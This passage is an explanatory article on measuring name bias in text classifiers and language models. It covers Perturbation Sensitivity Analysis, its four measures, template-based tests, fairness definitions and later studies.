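# Measuring name bias in language systems by swapping names: Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis and its successors

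## Why a name can change what a language system outputs

Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis (PSA) is a method for finding bias in software that scores text. A tester takes a sentence that mentions a person, changes only the name, and records how much the score changes. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell introduced the method at Google in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019). As an example, they ran "I hate" followed by each of four singers' names through a toxicity classifier, which rates how abusive a text is from 0 to 1, and a sentiment classifier, which rates its mood from -1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

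| Name after "I hate" | Toxicity score | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Timberlake | 0.90 | -0.30 |
| Katy Perry | 0.80 | -0.10 |
| Taylor Swift | 0.74 | -0.40 |
| Rihanna | 0.69 | -0.60 |

All four sentences express the same dislike in the same construction. Yet a website that hid every comment with a toxicity score of 0.75 or more would hide the ones about Timberlake and Perry and publish the ones about Swift and Rihanna. The two classifiers also rank the sentences differently. The sentence about Rihanna has the lowest toxicity score but the most negative sentiment score.

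### What the classifiers do

A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe one they built at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Human raters marked 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not, where a toxic comment was one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it was likely to make someone leave the discussion. Training adjusted a neural network to make its scores match the raters' labels as closely as possible. Whoever uses such a classifier picks a threshold, and every text that scores at or above it counts as toxic.

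The best-known toxicity classifier is Jigsaw's Perspective API, which dates from 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how its scores were used. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Social scientists used it to measure the tone of online debate. Developers of language models used it to remove toxic text from their training data, and evaluators used it again to grade the models' output. An error in how it scored a name or a word could therefore affect which comments readers saw, which texts a later model learned from, and what grade that model received.

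Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026; Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason. The problem will remain, because Detoxify, the open alternative that researchers use most, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it therefore inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They also caution that a classifier's score does not correspond to how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it. The gap of 0.21 between Timberlake and Rihanna matters when it moves a comment across a threshold or up a ranking, but it does not measure the amount of harm.

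Sentiment classifiers work in much the same way, but label mood rather than abuse. Analysts use them to measure slant in news coverage, predict stock prices and help detect hate speech. Many analysts now ask a general-purpose language model for the label instead of using a specialised classifier.

### How a name acquires an association

A classifier learns how to respond to a name such as "Rihanna" from its training data, not from a rule that someone wrote. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and training sets those numbers according to the words and labels that occur around it. If a name appears mostly in hostile comments, the name alone helps to predict the label "toxic", and training strengthens that link whether or not the name is abusive.

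Dixon and colleagues found that the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but in only 0.5% of comments overall. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share held in the training data, nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A network that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will be right more often than not on such data, but it will also give a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man", as early versions of their classifier did.

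Names work like this too, but people share them. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave GPT-2 XL, a language model trained on web pages, the single word "Donald" and looked at the word it predicted next. "Trump" had a probability of 71%. The probability rose to 99% after an opening about a CNN report, and was still 34% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald". The training text made the difference. Averaged over four such openings, GPT-2 XL completed the first names of people in the news with the famous surname 45% of the time, while an earlier model trained on fiction did so 5% of the time.

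Models that linked a first name to a famous person's surname also linked it to that person's reputation. Shwartz and colleagues had each model continue the phrase "Donald is a" fifty times, did the same for more than a hundred other first names, and ran a sentiment classifier on the results. GPT-2 XL's texts about Donald averaged 0.55 for negative sentiment, compared with 0.33 across all names. Fame does not explain every result, though, because that model's most negative texts were about Alice.

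The effect persists in newer and larger models. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news, after removing sentences that a name change would make false or ungrammatical. They asked seven language models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the person. The answers varied with the name in all 42 combinations of model and language. The larger models showed a stronger bias than the smaller ones in favour of politicians of the left and centre and against those of the right and far right.

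Even first names that don't refer to a celebrity can carry associations that affect a model's output. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a gap in a sentence with one of two first names and collected 300,000 answers. Gender influenced the choice most, followed by age, the popularity of the name, and race. The models had to pick one of the names, so the task forced a preference and is very different from making a decision about a person.

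### Three ideas of fairness

Whether a shifted score is also unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and computer scientists have several exact ones. One of them, individual fairness, requires that similar people receive similar treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a bank whose website decides which credit card to show each visitor. Two equally creditworthy visitors should have the same chance of seeing the good offer. Formally, let d(x, y) be the distance between persons x and y for the task at hand, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the various outcomes for x. The distance between M(x) and M(y) must not exceed d(x, y). The hard part is choosing d, because somebody has to decide how similar two people are, and Dwork and colleagues wanted that choice made in public.

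Group fairness criteria compare rates across groups. The simplest, statistical parity, requires a lender that approves 30% of applicants from one group to approve 30% from the other. Others compare error rates, such as whether a classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims as often as harmless comments about Christians. Parity alone is a weak guarantee because, as Dwork and colleagues observe, a firm can meet it while choosing the wrong people from a minority and so treating that minority's well-qualified members badly.

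*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction about a person as fair if its probabilities would be the same had that person's protected attribute, such as race, been different. In the paper's example, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race, without recording anyone's race. If a driver's race had been different, the colour of the car might have been different, and so might the price of insurance.

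*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) applied a narrower form of the idea to text by replacing one word for a group with another and comparing the scores. A toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. This narrower test is easy to run, because changing a word in a text is much cleaner than imagining a change in a person's race. But it also misses some unfairness. The car insurer would show no difference in a name-swap test, because the car is still red after the name on the form is changed.

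Prabhakaran and colleagues held that their measure, PSA, falls clearly under neither individual nor group fairness. Part of the reason is practical. Individual fairness requires detailed knowledge about people, which raises worries about surveillance, and group fairness requires sorting people into sensitive categories, which raises worries about discrimination. Online comments seldom come with either kind of information about the commenter. PSA also measures a property of the model before anyone has put it to use. A person named in a comment, such as Justin Timberlake, is not the one the toxicity classifier is making a decision about, so any harm probably falls on the commenter whose post is removed or the reader who sees abuse that the classifier scored too low.

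Who is harmed by a skewed score depends on how a website uses it. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that rates any comment containing "gay" too high. On a site that deletes high-scoring comments, the subject becomes hard to discuss. On a site where moderators read high-scoring comments first, the same comments may be published sooner than others. Dixon and colleagues therefore call the skew in the model "unintended bias" and reserve "unfair" for its consequences. PSA tests for unintended bias in this sense.

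### From résumés to templates to real comments

Social scientists were swapping names in experiments long before anyone tried it on software. In a correspondence test, researchers answer job advertisements with applications from invented people and count the replies. British researchers had run such tests since at least 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used this method to study race in Boston and Chicago. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer-service jobs. They usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one résumé and a distinctively white name to the other.

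They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names that failed this check, such as Jerome.

Résumés with white names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45%. This gap of 3.2 percentage points, or about 50% in relative terms, was as large as the gain from eight additional years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else about the applicants can explain the gap. It is less certain what the names conveyed to employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that some employers may not have noticed the names, that many African-Americans do not have such names, and that a name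 might suggest social class as well as race. To test the last possibility, they compared callback rates with the education of mothers who gave their children these names, and found little relation.

In language processing, the swap began as the template test, in which researchers write short sentences with a slot and fill it with different words. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote eleven templates, including "The conversation with <person> was <emotional situation word>" and "I saw <person> in the market". They filled the person slot with twenty African-American first names, twenty European-American ones, and pairs such as "my mother" and "my father", which produced 8,640 sentences. Their list of African-American names, taken from an earlier study of word associations, includes Jerome, so the two lines of research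 differed on what counts as a signal of race.

The systems came from a 2018 competition in which fifty teams predicted how positive a tweet was, or how much anger, fear, joy or sadness it expressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams ran their 219 entries on the template sentences without knowing what the sentences were for. For each entry, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the average score for one race or gender with the average for the other. When scoring how positive a sentence was, 29 of 36 entries gave consistently higher scores to sentences with European-American names, and 4 to sentences with African-American names. When scoring sadness, 35 of 46 gave higher scores to sentences with African-American names. Between 75% and 86% of entries, depending on the task, consistently scored one gender above the other.

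Most of these differences were small, averaging around 0.01 for race and at most 0.03 for gender, although a single pair of sentences could differ by as much as 0.34. With 1,584 pairs per entry in the gender comparison, even a slight tendency to score one gender higher becomes statistically significant. On the four templates without emotion words, which allowed only 44 comparisons, 31 of the 36 entries for positivity showed no significant gender difference.

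The source of the bias is harder to establish. A simple baseline trained only on the competition's own tweets gave slightly higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with European-American names, the opposite of most entries. This suggests that the bias in those entries came from the ready-made word lists and word representations that many teams had added, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not test those parts separately.

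In Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis (PSA), Prabhakaran and colleagues put names into comments that people had written on Facebook, Reddit and a fitness forum, instead of into template sentences. A template sentence such as "I saw Ebony in the market" is easy to control but looks little like what people post online. Garg and colleagues had also used real comments, but they swapped words that refer to groups. PSA swaps the names of well-known people, about whom the training text contains many opinions. Its four measures summarise how much scores and labels change.

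The method also needs no labelled data because it only compares the model's scores before and after the swap, so testers can run it on any collection of text, including text from a platform that the model's developers never considered. Without labels, however, a tester can see that a score changed but not which of the two scores was closer to correct. The tester therefore has to assume that the score should not have changed, which is false for some names and sentences.

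## Choosing the sentences and the place where the name goes

PSA needs a set of sentences and, in each one, a word to replace with names. Prabhakaran and colleagues call this word the anchor. The choice of sentences and anchors affects the result, because a name that fits badly into its sentence can shift a classifier's score even if the classifier has no bias about the name.

### Four thousand comments

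Voigt, Jurgens and colleagues (2018), in *RtGender*, gathered more than 25 million online comments to study how people respond to women and to men. Each comment answers a post or talk by someone of known gender. Prabhakaran and colleagues used four of the dataset's five sources, leaving out replies to TED talks.

| Source | Whose posts the comments answer | Comments available |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, politicians | Members of the US Congress | 13.9 million |
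| Facebook, public figures | Journalists, actors, athletes and novelists | 10.7 million |
| Reddit | Users of many different forums | 1.5 million |
| Fitocracy | People logging their exercise on a fitness site | 0.3 million |

The researchers drew 1,000 comments at random from each source. Each comment was at most 50 words long and contained a third-person singular pronoun, such as "she" or "him". They balanced female and male pronouns across the set. They picked one pronoun in each comment as the anchor and replaced it with each name in turn from a list of controversial public figures. A list of 100 names, for example, would turn 1,000 comments into 100,000.

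The sources differ in tone as well as subject. Voigt and colleagues describe the language on Fitocracy as often very positive and the Facebook comments as noisy. Prabhakaran and colleagues wanted varied contexts because a name sometimes carries information that the score should reflect, and variety keeps a few such sentences from deciding the result. But the comments are replies presented without what they reply to, which on Facebook may be a photo or a link. Swapping the name may turn a remark about a senator's vote into a remark about a singer, with nothing in the text to explain it.

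### Why the anchor is a pronoun

A tester could instead search for comments that already contain a name and replace that name. The topics of the comments would then depend on the list of names. A search for the names of American politicians, for instance, would find mostly comments about American politics, whereas "she" and "he" appear in comments about anyone.

Pronouns also make the method easier to apply to other languages. In many languages they form a closed class, a small set of frequent words that rarely grows, so a tester can list them. Prabhakaran and colleagues name Japanese and Malay as exceptions. Japanese speakers often refer to people by name or title, so a short list of pronouns would miss many mentions. Spanish speakers usually drop the subject pronoun, leaving no word to replace, and Finnish uses the same pronoun for women and men, so there are no female and male pronouns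 to balance.

Even in English, the 2019 set covers only "she" and "he" and their other forms. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues reused the procedure on 1,000 Reddit sentences in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020). They replaced the pronoun with phrases such as "a deaf person" and also left non-binary pronouns to future work. Singular "they" would be harder to search for, because "they" usually refers to several people.

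### The pronoun left behind

PSA replaces one pronoun per comment, but a comment may contain two. In "He lost because he never listens", both pronouns refer to the same man, and a tester can replace either.

| Pronoun replaced | With a man's name | With a woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| First | Justin Timberlake lost because he never listens | Rihanna lost because he never listens |
| Second | He lost because Justin Timberlake never listens | He lost because Rihanna never listens |

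Only the first version about Timberlake keeps the original meaning, a complaint about a man who lost through his own fault. "Rihanna lost because he never listens" blames an unnamed man for her defeat. If a classifier scores these two sentences differently, it may be responding to the change in who is blamed. Replacing the second pronoun changes the meaning even when the gender matches, because readers will take "he" and "Justin Timberlake" for two people.

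Prabhakaran and colleagues wanted comments that stayed grammatical with a name in them, but they describe no step for handling other pronouns in the same comment. Their balance of female and male pronouns helps with averages, because women's and men's names are mismatched equally often if leftover pronouns are equally common in both halves of the set. Within a single comment, however, a leftover "he" or "she" still fits names of only one gender. Two of the four PSA measures record how far scores spread within each comment, so leftover pronouns can inflate them when the list includes both women's and men's names.

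Some evidence suggests that odd sentences get different scores. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) replaced the names in 8,891 English tweets with common names of the same gender from various countries, then ran the tweets through a widely used sentiment classifier. For all 15 countries in their results, the swap made negative labels more common and positive labels less common. Even British names raised the number of negative labels by 5.4%. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that the swaps produced tweets slightly unlike the ones people write.

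They also measured each version's perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. Among versions of the same tweet, higher perplexity correlated weakly with less positive sentiment (about -0.14). This does not fully separate oddness from bias, since a name may be unexpected because the training text rarely mentions people from that country. It is still a reason to compare names with one another as well as with the original sentence, because the PSA measure that compares each name with the original pronoun also picks up any general effect of the swap.

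One remedy is to change every word that refers to the person. Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this in *BiasFinder* with software that identifies expressions referring to the same person. When "Jake" becomes "Julia", "his" becomes "her" and "he" becomes "she". Because the software makes mistakes, they kept only texts in which it found a single person. Two native English speakers then rated samples of the resulting texts for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 3. The texts from the gender test averaged 2.61, compared with 2.03 for those from an earlier tool. Texts in which the name's nationality changed but its gender stayed the same scored a full 3.

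Swapping only names of the same gender is the safest option, but it doesn't let a tester compare women's names with men's. Changing all the pronouns to match the name allows that comparison, but the score then reflects the pronouns as well as the name.

Software that replaces a pronoun with a name must account for the pronoun's grammatical role. A name that replaces "her" needs an apostrophe and an s in "her teacher", but not in "proud of her". Programs that swap gender have the same problem, because "her" can become either "his" or "him". *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes a different mistake, in which a program changes "she" and "queen" to "he" and "king" but leaves the name Elizabeth unchanged.

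### How much the wording matters

A tester who writes the sentences can avoid pronouns that don't match the name. Each of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's eleven templates has one slot for a person, and the only template with a gendered pronoun uses "himself" or "herself" to match. With so few templates, however, the result can depend on how the tester phrased them.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote 40 new wordings of seven of those templates and had a small group of language-processing experts check them. For example, they changed "The conversation with <person> was <emotional word>" to "My interaction with <person> was <emotional word>". For each wording, they tested whether a sentiment classifier gave significantly higher scores to male or female versions. The result differed from that of the original template in 13 of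 the 40 cases. An advantage for male versions disappeared in nine cases, appeared where there had been none in three, and moved to female versions in one.

In another test, they measured what share of character traits a language model linked more strongly with male words than with female ones. With the template "<person> is <trait>", the share for negative traits was 21%. Changing "is" to "was" raised it to 71%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 3%.

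Some of the rewordings did alter the meaning. One turned "<person> feels <emotion>" into a sentence about a person dealing with an emotional situation. Seshadri and colleagues had asked only for similar content. The objection that the meaning changed hardly applies, however, to a change of tense.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, independently found the same instability and showed that it can change which of two models looks less biased. In one test they studied, a model judges whether a sentence such as "The man bought a bagel" follows from "The doctor bought a bagel". The correct answer is that it neither follows nor contradicts, so the test counts any other answer as a gendered assumption about doctors. When they negated the verbs in both sentences, one model's measured bias fell from 41.64 to 13.40 and its ranking against another model reversed. The same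 rewording can raise the measured bias of one model and lower that of another. Selvam and colleagues conclude that such tests also count ordinary failures to understand a sentence as social bias.

Sentences that people wrote for their own purposes have this problem too. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) changed a word or two of a film review and then swapped a different word for a near-synonym. One review compared a film to a bad high school production of "Grease". After they replaced "grease" with "musicals", swapping "bad" for "unhealthy" flipped a classifier's label from negative to positive. For about 96% of the reviews, they could produce a similarly fragile sentence by changing 1.3 words on average, even when the classifier had been trained to resist synonym swaps.

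They were searching for failures, so 96% is not an estimate of how often ordinary sentences are fragile. But it does mean that a swap with no effect in one sentence may have an effect in a nearly identical one. Zhang and colleagues therefore test for bias by averaging a swap's effect over many similar sentences. For the same reason, 4,000 varied comments are a much safer basis for a conclusion than eleven templates.

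### Templates written by a language model

A language model can write thousands of templates, and the tester can decide in advance what each one should convey. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They set up four tasks each for politicians, countries and companies, such as judging whether a country's action is credible or how risky a company is.

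For each task, GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences with an X in place of the name. Each request specified a label and a few random keywords. The model had to convey the label through the content alone, in a journalistic or formal style, without mentioning real places or events. In one sentence, X announces an ambitious policy plan, but its "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". The correct label is "not credible", whether X is Sweden or Algeria.

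They then filled in the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. Sixteen models that anyone can download, mostly from Meta and Alibaba, classified the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the instructions. This produced 1.9 billion data points.

To score a name, they gave each label a weight, higher for more favourable labels. In the credibility task, "credible" counts as 2 and "not credible" as 1. If a model gives "credible" a probability of 10% for some country, that country's raw score s is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. They then standardised it against all the other countries in the same template:

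δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average raw score of all countries in that template, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out those scores are. If μ is 1.2 and σ is 0.05, the country's standardised score is -2. The country's score for a task is the average of its standardised scores over the templates, and its overall score is the average of its task scores.

Standardising removes the sentence's own effect on the score, so harsh and friendly sentences can be averaged together. But it hides how large the effect of the name is. If all the raw scores in a template lie within a thousandth of each other, the lowest can still come out at -2, although no label would change. The standardised scores in each template also average zero, so they show which names a model scores more favourably than others on the list, but not whether it scores all of them too harshly.

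| Names | Higher average score | Lower average score |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, by alignment | Left to centre: +0.040 | Right and far right: -0.052 |
| Politicians, by gender | Women: +0.075 | Men: -0.019 |
| Countries | Western industrialised: +0.277 | Global South: -0.053 |
| Companies | Western: +0.045 | Global South: -0.023 |

Scores differed much more between individual names than between these groups. Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea -1.26, while Jacinda Ardern scored +0.55 and Donald Trump -0.87. Scores also depended on the task. Far-right politicians scored slightly above the others for leadership. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but -0.427 when models graded breaches of international law. Financial companies scored above average for product quality but below average when models judged regulatory violations. Some patterns had little to do with politics or reputation.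 Overall, the models treated Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar more alike than any other two politicians, which suggests that a shared first name was enough to make the answers similar.

The bias was more than twice as strong in English as in Russian or Chinese, but it mostly favoured the same groups. Chinese and Russian names each did worse in their own language than in English. Larger models showed a stronger bias than smaller ones, while training a model to follow instructions weakened it.

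To check whether artificial sentences give the same results as real ones, Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the scoring on news sentences, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements. For each collection they generated a matching artificial set and correlated the names' scores on the two. Across seven models and three languages, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, and 87 of the 105 were at least 0.80. This is strong evidence that names rank similarly in artificial and real sentences, though it is not completely independent, because GPT-5.1 also rewrote real sentences that contained clues to the person, such as gender or a specific policy. The check covered politicians, parties, companies and news sources but not countries, so the widest gap in the table was not tested against real text.

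The design's main advantage over PSA's unlabelled comments is that each sentence has a correct answer. Elbouanani and colleagues could therefore compare each answer with the label they had asked for. Accuracy was usually highest for names with average scores, and many names that the models strongly favoured or disfavoured had lower accuracy. For North Korea, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.10 below the average for countries.

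This advantage depends on the sentences determining the label, and some may not. The average F1 score was 0.87 for judging countries' credibility but 0.38 for grading companies' violations on a six-step scale from "no violation" to "fraud". The models may be bad at the second task, but neighbouring grades are also hard to tell apart. In one sentence for the financial-risk task, X faced "noticeable delays and irregularities", which a careful reader could call either a moderate or a high risk. When the wording fits more than one label, a model can use background information about the company without ignoring the evidence in the sentence.

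The templates are also simpler than real comments, since they are single, formal sentences without the slang, insults and half-finished arguments that a comment filter has to handle. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in phrasing still affect their scores, and that longer texts might weaken or strengthen the bias. A newspaper would still need to run the test on its own comments to learn how its filter treats the people its readers argue about.

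## The four measures and what the 2019 experiment found

PSA summarizes the scores of the name-swapped comments in four measures. Let X be the set of comments and N the list of names. The score of an original comment x is f(x), and its score after name n replaces the pronoun is f(xₙ). ScoreSens, ScoreDev and ScoreRange are calculated from these scores, while LabelDist also requires a threshold.

### The formulas

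ScoreSens describes a single name. It is the average change in score when that name replaces the pronoun:

ScoreSens(n) = mean over x in X of [f(xₙ) − f(x)]

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives "I hate her" a score of 0.75 and "She won again" a score of 0.05. Replacing the pronoun with Rihanna's name changes the scores to 0.69 and 0.07. The changes are -0.06 and +0.02, so ScoreSens for Rihanna, which is their average, is -0.02.

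ScoreDev and ScoreRange describe the whole list of names. For each comment, the tester takes the scores it received with all the different names and works out how spread out they are. Averaging over the comments gives the measure:

ScoreDev = mean over x in X of [standard deviation of f(xₙ) across all n in N]

ScoreRange = mean over x in X of [highest f(xₙ) − lowest f(xₙ)]

The four "I hate" sentences show the arithmetic for one comment. Their toxicity scores were 0.90, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.69, which average 0.7825. The scores differ from that average by 0.1175, 0.0175, -0.0425 and -0.0925. Squaring these differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.078. The range is 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21.

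| The four "I hate" sentences | Toxicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.78 | -0.35 |
| Standard deviation | 0.078 | 0.180 |
| Range | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the scale | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| Range as a share of the scale | 21% | 25% |

The sentiment scores look more than twice as spread out, but the sentiment scale is twice as wide as the toxicity scale. Once that is taken into account, the two classifiers are nearly equally sensitive to these four names. (Some statisticians divide by one less than the number of scores, which would raise the standard deviations to 0.090 and 0.208. With a long list of names the choice hardly matters.)

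LabelDist measures how much the set of flagged comments changes. Let A be the set of original comments that score at or above the threshold, and Aₙ the set of comments that do so with name n. The Jaccard distance between the two sets is

1 − |A ∩ Aₙ| / |A ∪ Aₙ|

where |A ∩ Aₙ| is the number of comments in both sets and |A ∪ Aₙ| the number in at least one of them. The distance is 0 if the classifier flags exactly the same comments with the name as without it, and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. LabelDist is the average of this distance over all the names.

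### Results on the four sources

Prabhakaran and colleagues ran a toxicity model and a sentiment model on the comments from Facebook, Reddit and Fitocracy. They did not name the models but described both as competitive on standard tests.

| Source of the comments | ScoreDev, toxicity | ScoreDev, sentiment | ScoreRange, toxicity | ScoreRange, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, public figures | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.118 | 0.420 |
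| Facebook, politicians | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.360 |
| Reddit | 0.022 | 0.072 | 0.107 | 0.376 |
| Fitocracy | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.364 |

A typical comment's toxicity score was about 0.11 higher with the highest-scoring name than with the lowest-scoring one. The four sources gave similar results, although replies to public figures scored 12% to 17% above the average of the other three sources on every measure.

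Prabhakaran and colleagues concluded that the sentiment model was much more sensitive to names. Its ScoreDev was a little over three times as high, but its scale is twice as wide, so after correcting for scale it was about 1.6 times as sensitive. This comparison is still rough, because a model may use only a small part of its scale. If most comments had toxicity scores between 0 and 0.1, a shift of 0.02 could move a comment past many others in a ranking. Comparing ScoreDev with the spread of scores among the original comments would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that spread.

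The numbers in the table are probably higher than they would be for the names of private individuals, because the researchers chose controversial people, whose names they expected to carry strong associations. They took these people from a list based on how often editors change each person's Wikipedia page.

The 2019 paper reported the toxicity model's results on Reddit for individual names. Some names raised the score by over 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors tended to raise it more than musicians and athletes did. The published chart shows each person's gender and type of career but not their name, so readers cannot check whether, for example, a scandal explains an unusually high value.

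These averages are small compared with the ranges. If one name scored highest in every Reddit comment and another scored lowest in every comment, the difference between their ScoreSens values would equal ScoreRange, which was 0.107. The actual difference between the extreme names was about 0.05. So the highest- and lowest-scoring names must vary between comments, and much of the spread depends on how a name combines with the words around it. Some of the spread may come from pronouns that don't match the new name's gender, and some from the kind of fragility that can flip a classifier's label when one harmless word changes.

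Prabhakaran and colleagues also suspected that names matter less in comments that are already very toxic. For each comment, they averaged the size of the score change over all names, regardless of direction, and compared it with the original score. The correlation was -0.48, so changing the name tended to affect the scores of milder comments more, but this leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. The "I hate" sentences are an exception, with high toxicity scores and a range about twice the average.

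### Changes that cancel out

ScoreSens keeps the sign of each change, so it shows whether a name tends to raise or lower scores. But changes in opposite directions cancel. If a name raises one comment's score by 0.10 and lowers another's by 0.10, its ScoreSens is zero, the same as for a name with no effect.

The measure that Garg and colleagues used for identity terms, the counterfactual token fairness gap, avoids this by averaging the size of the changes. Let Φ(x) be the set of texts made by replacing an identity term in x with other terms. The gap for x is

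gap(x) = mean over x′ in Φ(x) of |f(x) − f(x′)|

and the gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that contain such a term. For the name with changes of +0.10 and -0.10, the same calculation gives 0.10.

Their toxicity classifier's scores for five short sentences show how much the sign can matter. It gave "Some people are Jewish" a score of 0.28. Replacing "Jewish" with another term changed the score as follows:

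| Replacement | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | +0.70 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | +0.18 |
| Christian | 0.04 | -0.24 |
| straight | 0.02 | -0.26 |

Over these four replacements the gap is 0.345. If the signs are kept, the changes average only 0.095.

The absolute value, however, removes the direction of the change. A gap of 0.10 could come from a name that makes every comment look more toxic, one that makes every comment look less toxic, or one with erratic effects. Erratic effects are still a problem, since a commenter whose post is removed isn't helped when the same name keeps someone else's post up. Both versions are therefore worth reporting. Prabhakaran and colleagues used both, since "perturbation score sensitivity" means the absolute change in their analysis of the -0.48 correlation.

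An average can also hide rare but large failures. Garg and colleagues define a classifier as fair only if no replacement changes any score by more than a chosen tolerance, ε. A classifier with a tiny average gap could still exceed ε by a wide margin on a few comments.

The gap can also be used to roughly compare names with identity terms. On harmless comments of at most ten words, Garg and colleagues' classifier had a gap of 0.140 before they tried to reduce it. If the scores for different names follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.022, two randomly chosen names differ by about 0.025 on average. The studies used different classifiers, and one word counts for more in a short comment than in a long one. Still, the gap for identity terms is more than five times as large, which suggests that words for groups affect toxicity scores considerably more than the names of famous people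 do.

### The effect of having any name at all

ScoreSens also includes any general effect of replacing a pronoun with a name. If the names on a list raise the toxicity score by 0.02 on average, a name with a ScoreSens of +0.03 is only 0.01 above the average, and a name with a ScoreSens of zero is 0.02 below it.

A tester can remove the shared effect by subtracting the average ScoreSens of the whole list. The original score f(x) appears in both terms and drops out, which leaves a comparison between one name and the others:

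ScoreSens(n) − average ScoreSens = mean over x in X of [f(xₙ) − average of f(xₘ) over all m in N]

This corrected value would be better for ranking names, but the uncorrected value is more useful for seeing what happens when a commenter writes a person's name instead of "she".

ScoreDev and ScoreRange have the opposite limitation because neither uses the original comment's score. If every name raised every score by 0.20, both would be zero. A website that filtered comments with such a model would treat all the people on the list alike, but would delete far more comments that mention someone by name.

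### Longer lists give wider ranges

Adding a name to the list can widen the range of scores for a comment but never narrow it. Statisticians in manufacturing have long had tables for this effect, because they use the range of a few measurements to check whether a machine is working. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* gives an expected range of 1.128 standard deviations for two values from a bell curve and 2.326 for five. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives 3.078 for ten values and 5.015 for a hundred.

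| Names on the list | Expected range, in standard deviations | Expected ScoreRange if the standard deviation is 0.022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 0.11 |

In the 2019 results, ScoreRange was between 4.7 and 5.2 times ScoreDev, about what a list of a hundred names would produce if scores followed a bell curve. Real scores may not, and the paper doesn't give the length of its list, so this is only a plausibility check. ScoreRange tends to grow as names are added, so a tester who gets a ScoreRange of 0.07 from ten names on another model has no reason to think that model is less biased. ScoreDev barely changes with the length of the list, unless the list is very short, so it is the safer measure for comparing studies.

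A related problem arises when a tester first computes an average for each name or group and then compares the highest average with the lowest. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this for measures of how a model's accuracy or error rate varies between groups of people. Each group's rate comes from a limited sample and so contains some random error. Even if a model is equally accurate for all groups, the measured rates will differ, and any measure of their spread will be above zero. For the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, the expected excess is exact:

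expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group rates

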